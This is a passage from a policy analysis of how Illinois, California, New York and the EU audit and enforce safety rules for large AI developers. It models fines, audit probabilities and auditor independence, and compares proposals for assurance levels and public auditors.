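Illinois avoids the commitment problem at the audit stage by requiring every large developer to have an audit each year. Developers therefore don't have to believe an inspector's promise, and no inspector can save money by skipping a visit. In the running example, a developer complies if its audit probability is at least 0.222, and the Illinois requirement makes that probability 1.

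Missing audits will also be easy to notice. The state publishes a list of registered developers, and each large developer must publish its audit report even if the auditor found nothing wrong, so anyone can check the list against the reports. But the developer has 30 days to publish the report after receiving it, and the law sets no date by which the auditor must finish. A developer that disputes a draft could therefore delay publication for months without breaking the 30-day rule.

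Enforcement after a finding is much less certain. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the act doesn't require a lawsuit after a bad report. The commitment problem has moved from the audit to the lawsuit. Suing a large AI company is expensive, and an Attorney General with other cases may let a violation go, much as an inspector may skip an audit that isn't worth its cost.

Rivals will see this happen, because the report has to describe any material violation. Suppose developers think the Attorney General is equally likely to be strict or lax. A strict one brings lawsuits for 90 per cent of reported violations and a lax one for 10 per cent, so developers expect a lawsuit with probability 0.5. If a report then describes a violation and no lawsuit follows, the probability that the Attorney General is strict falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.10, and the expected probability of a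 lawsuit falls to 0.18. When an audit is certain, the deterrence threshold applies to the probability of a lawsuit instead of the probability of an audit. The threshold is 0.222 in the running example, so a single reported violation that goes unpunished makes violating worthwhile for all six developers, unless bad publicity adds enough to the penalty.

The Attorney General could reduce this risk by announcing in advance which violations will lead to a lawsuit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk industries. It similarly recommends linking audit results to enforcement and having developers commit before an audit to what they will do after each possible result.

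### What a fine of $1 million can deter

If an audit is certain, the deterrence formula implies that a developer complies when its gain from a violation is no more than df / (1 − d), where f is the fine and d is the detection probability. The table applies this to the Illinois limits, assuming that a lawsuit always follows detection. Two of its detection probabilities are the rough estimates for Gujarat's auditors before and after the reform there.

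| Detection probability | Largest gain that a $1 million fine outweighs | Largest gain that a $3 million fine outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (Gujarat, before the reform) | $0.5 million | $1.6 million |
| 0.5 | $1 million | $3 million |
| 0.86 (Gujarat, after the reform) | $6.1 million | $18.4 million |
| 0.9 | $9 million | $27 million |

A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $42 million a month. Skipping a safety test to release an important model a few weeks early could therefore be worth more than any amount in the first column. The amounts in the table are also high estimates, because they are based on a company losing its gain when it is caught. The act provides for a fine but not for taking back what the company earned. If the company keeps the gain, a $1 million fine with a detection probability of 0.9 outweighs only gains below $0.9 million.

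The Attorney General could count several violations in one case, which would raise the total. Publicity adds a further penalty, but its size is hard to predict. The penalty for operating without registering is smaller still, at $1,000 a day or $365,000 a year.

The fine needed to deter a violation depends on what the developer gains from it, not on the harm it might cause. If an audit and a lawsuit are certain and the probability of detection is 0.9, a fine of $2.2 million deters a violation worth $20 million to the developer, even if the violation risks a billion-dollar disaster. This is fortunate, because some disasters would cost more than any company could pay. Legislators should therefore base the maximum fine on what developers save by breaking the rules. The Illinois limits are the same for a company with revenue of $500 million and one with revenue of $50 billion.

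### Auditors that developers choose and pay

The fines in Illinois can deter much larger violations if audits are accurate, but the law lets the developer choose its auditor. It bans financial ties between the two and fees that depend on the result. These rules don't remove the auditor's interest in being hired again next year, which was also a danger under Gujarat's old system. Unlike that system, Illinois doesn't limit how many years an auditor can work for the same company. Unlike the Gujarat reform, it also doesn't have anyone repeat part of an auditor's work.

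A developer could also look for a lenient auditor during the year. The act doesn't require it to disclose dismissing an auditor before the report was finished. Suppose a violator can try up to three auditors, who make independent mistakes, and keeps the first one who would clear it. If each auditor detects a violation with probability 0.9, the violator's chance of a clean report rises from 10 to 27 per cent. If the probability is 0.5, the chance rises from 50 to 88 per cent, and even an audit that is certain to take place no longer deters violations in the running example.

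The act makes an auditor's work hard to check afterwards. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may forbid it to take notes or to copy, keep or remove anything. A second auditor could then examine the evidence only at the developer's premises, and only if the developer still had it.

California's AB 1405 requires a more informative audit report than Illinois does, but it lets the company keep the report private, whereas the Illinois report is published. Under AB 1405, the report must list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in access. Illinois requires a description of the method and of the information reviewed, but no list of gaps. Readers need this list because access was among the weakest parts of the published evaluations that Staufer and colleagues scored. AB 1405 also requires auditors to keep their reports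 and the supporting documents for at least ten years.

California's supervision of auditors relies on complaints. The agency may investigate an auditor after someone reports misconduct, and may remove it from the register. But the audited company is often the only outsider that has seen the report, and it has no reason to complain about a lenient auditor. The auditor's own employees might complain, and the law protects them from retaliation. Random checks of finished audits would be a better way to find lenient auditors, and the ten-year archive would make these checks possible.

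The final law is also weaker than an earlier draft of AB 1405 in CalMatters' record. The draft barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for twelve months after an audit. The final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while they are working on that client's audit, so they can still hope for an offer soon afterwards.

SB 813 gives developers some reason to hire an auditor voluntarily. If somebody sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This rewards a clean audit, but a developer can keep a bad report private, and outsiders then can't tell that developer from one that never commissioned an audit. The organisations recognised under SB 813 must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding,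 but they don't have to report what they found.

### One audit a year for models that keep changing

An Illinois developer arranges its own audit, so it knows roughly when the auditor will come. American polluters emitted less pollution on days when they knew a monitor was running, and an AI company could similarly take more care in the weeks before its audit. Its conduct during the rest of the year would then depend on whether the auditor can find old violations. Under the act, the auditor assesses whether the company has complied, so the audit can cover past conduct.

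An audit can find old violations only if the company's records show them. The act requires a developer to keep the full audit report, and any passages it removed from other published documents, but sets no retention period for test logs or training records. A company could lawfully delete the evidence of a skipped test before the auditor arrived, unless its own framework or another law required it to keep that evidence. The auditor could ask for the records from a few randomly chosen past dates, but this works only if the company had to keep them.

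A clean report also goes out of date quickly. Suppose the chance that a developer's last audit stops being informative is 50 per cent each quarter, instead of the 20 per cent assumed earlier. The chance of a violation after a clean audit then rises from 2 to 9 per cent within one quarter and to 16 per cent after a year, close to the 17 per cent readers would assume without an audit. The Illinois report has no expiry date, so for much of the year customers may rely on a result that is no longer very informative.

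Developers must fill some of this gap. When they release a new or substantially modified model in Illinois, they must publish a summary of its risks and of how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal risks, normally every three months. National Law Review reports that New York's current guidance also sets quarterly deadlines. Developers write these summaries themselves, and in Illinois an auditor might not examine them until months later.

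Brundage and colleagues propose a schedule that suits changing models better. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, at intervals and carry out extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. Automated monitoring would track what changes from day to day, such as a public model's behaviour. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse automatically when they no longer did. This would address the problem of outdated clean reports, but a company could still prepare for a review that it knows a release will trigger.

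The standard can also change between audits. An Illinois developer writes its own framework and can revise it at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that can't keep a promise can therefore withdraw it. Vague promises are also harder to break, and rivals who see a vague framework pass an audit may copy it. An auditor could discourage this by describing how the framework has changed since the last report, but the act doesn't require that.

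### Who can read an Illinois audit report

In Illinois, the state may not see the whole report. The developer sends the redacted version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and if they ask for access, the act again provides for a redacted version. But another provision exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the drafters apparently expected the state to hold some. Unless the Attorney General obtains one, they may have only the text available to the public when deciding whether to sue. An official deciding whether a company broke the law may need technical details about how it stores its weights, even though customers don't.

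The next auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, which should include last year's audit report. It has no such right to the previous auditor's notes, and the developer may have prevented that auditor from taking any. The act also doesn't settle whether a new auditor should form its own view before reading the old report.

A company's rivals will learn which parts of its framework it failed to follow, unless it redacts those findings. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws, and it must normally explain each redaction. But each company chooses its own auditor, so a bad report may reflect a strict auditor and is weaker evidence of what other companies can expect from theirs.

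Different rules apply to serious incidents. Developers must report them to Illinois within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from freedom of information requests. California also exempts incident reports, along with assessments of internal risks, from its public records law. From 2029, Illinois will publish an anonymous, aggregated summary of the incident reports each year. Because there are so few large developers, readers may be able to tell which one had an incident without getting the details that would help others avoid one.

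Confidential reports can still be useful to other inspectors. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange them through an existing platform for financial regulators. In Texas, a violation at one plant helped to predict violations at the owner's other plants, which supports the idea. The Illinois act lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government and to appropriate state agencies, but doesn't mention regulators in other states. It also lets a developer follow a federal rule instead if that rule is at least as strict and requires equivalent audits, in which case a federal agency could end up with the best file on the company.

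### Inspectors that decide case by case

In Illinois an audit is certain but the fine is small, while in the European Union the fine is large but the chance of an evaluation is uncertain. A company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million in the European Union. If the company stood to gain $100 million from a violation, and an evaluation had a 0.9 probability of detecting it, an evaluation probability of 0.159 a year would deter the company. The $3 million fine in Illinois would not deter it, even with a certain audit.

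The European fine has this effect only if the AI Office keeps evaluating often enough. If the office decides case by case whether an evaluation is worthwhile, a large fine may lead it to evaluate less often, as in Tsebelis's model. Developers have no announced evaluation rate to rely on. If the office publishes nothing when it finds no violation, they also can't tell whether it is inspecting actively or lacks staff. The act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and source code, but the office could presumably publish the number of its evaluations without revealing either.

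The AI Office has advantages that private auditors lack. Developers don't choose or pay it, and it can build up its own file on each of them over the years. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which matters more than a fine when a disaster could not be repaired.

In the running example, the inspector enforces the rules more strictly when violations could cause a catastrophe, but the public is no safer on average. If the inspector's loss from an undetected violation rises from 1 to 1,000, auditing becomes so attractive that the violation rate falls from 17 to 0.03 per cent. But the expected harm from undetected violations doubles, from 0.13 to 0.27 per developer per period, because each one does a thousand times as much damage. A binding audit rule would deter nearly all violations for the cost of the audits. This calculation assumes that the inspector takes the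 full harm into account and has the staff to act on it; the results would be worse with a less attentive inspector.

New York leaves even more questions open. Neither Infobae nor The Paypers reports how often the Binghamton centre will evaluate each developer or whether it will publish the results. Without a legal right of access, the centre would need the developers' cooperation to study unreleased models. Developers do have to renew their registration with the state every two years, and sooner if the information changes materially, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

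### Levels of assurance and public auditors

Where no law requires an audit, developers decide how much an outside assessor sees. Brundage and colleagues report that, at the start of 2026, a developer that gave access to non-public information usually did so under an individually negotiated contract, whose terms the public rarely saw. The developer could strongly influence when the assessment took place, what it covered and whether the results were published. Readers of a favourable report therefore couldn't rule out that the assessor had softened or withheld worse findings.

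Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for developers of the most capable models. The companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach the second level, where auditors see more non-public information and look at risks across the whole company. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

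Publishing the level would help readers interpret a clean audit. But the levels describe how much access an auditor has and how far the auditor trusts the company, not how many violations it finds. An auditor with excellent access and a poor method could earn a high level and still miss most violations. The levels would be more useful if someone regularly repeated a sample of audits at each level and published how much the first auditors had missed.

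To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and for a body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Illinois has none of these. California's registry comes closest to the proposed body, but it lacks the PCAOB's regular inspections.

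Stein and colleagues would give public bodies a larger role. In the nine industries they studied, public bodies were more involved where information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to verify, and the risks were uncertain and could harm outsiders. American aviation authorities, for example, help design audits, collect evidence and judge it, whereas private auditors do most of this work for radio equipment. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical evaluations that need access to the inside of a model. Private firms under public oversight could handle governance, security and tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

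Under this division, private auditors are a reasonable choice for much of the Illinois audit, which mostly concerns procedures and security, but the public oversight is missing. The study describes how existing regimes divide the work and doesn't measure which of them catch more violations. It estimates that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, but calls this a rough first approximation. A state that created such a body but understaffed it could end up with the weak inspector in Lukyanov's model, whose missed audits persuade developers that nobody is checking.

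Another of their suggestions, which would require fewer staff, is for public authorities to maintain a pool of private auditors and appoint one with suitable expertise to each audit. An Illinois developer could still pay for the audit through a fee, as it already does for the administration of the act. Developers could no longer search for a lenient auditor, but someone would probably also have to check the auditors' work, as in the Gujarat reform.
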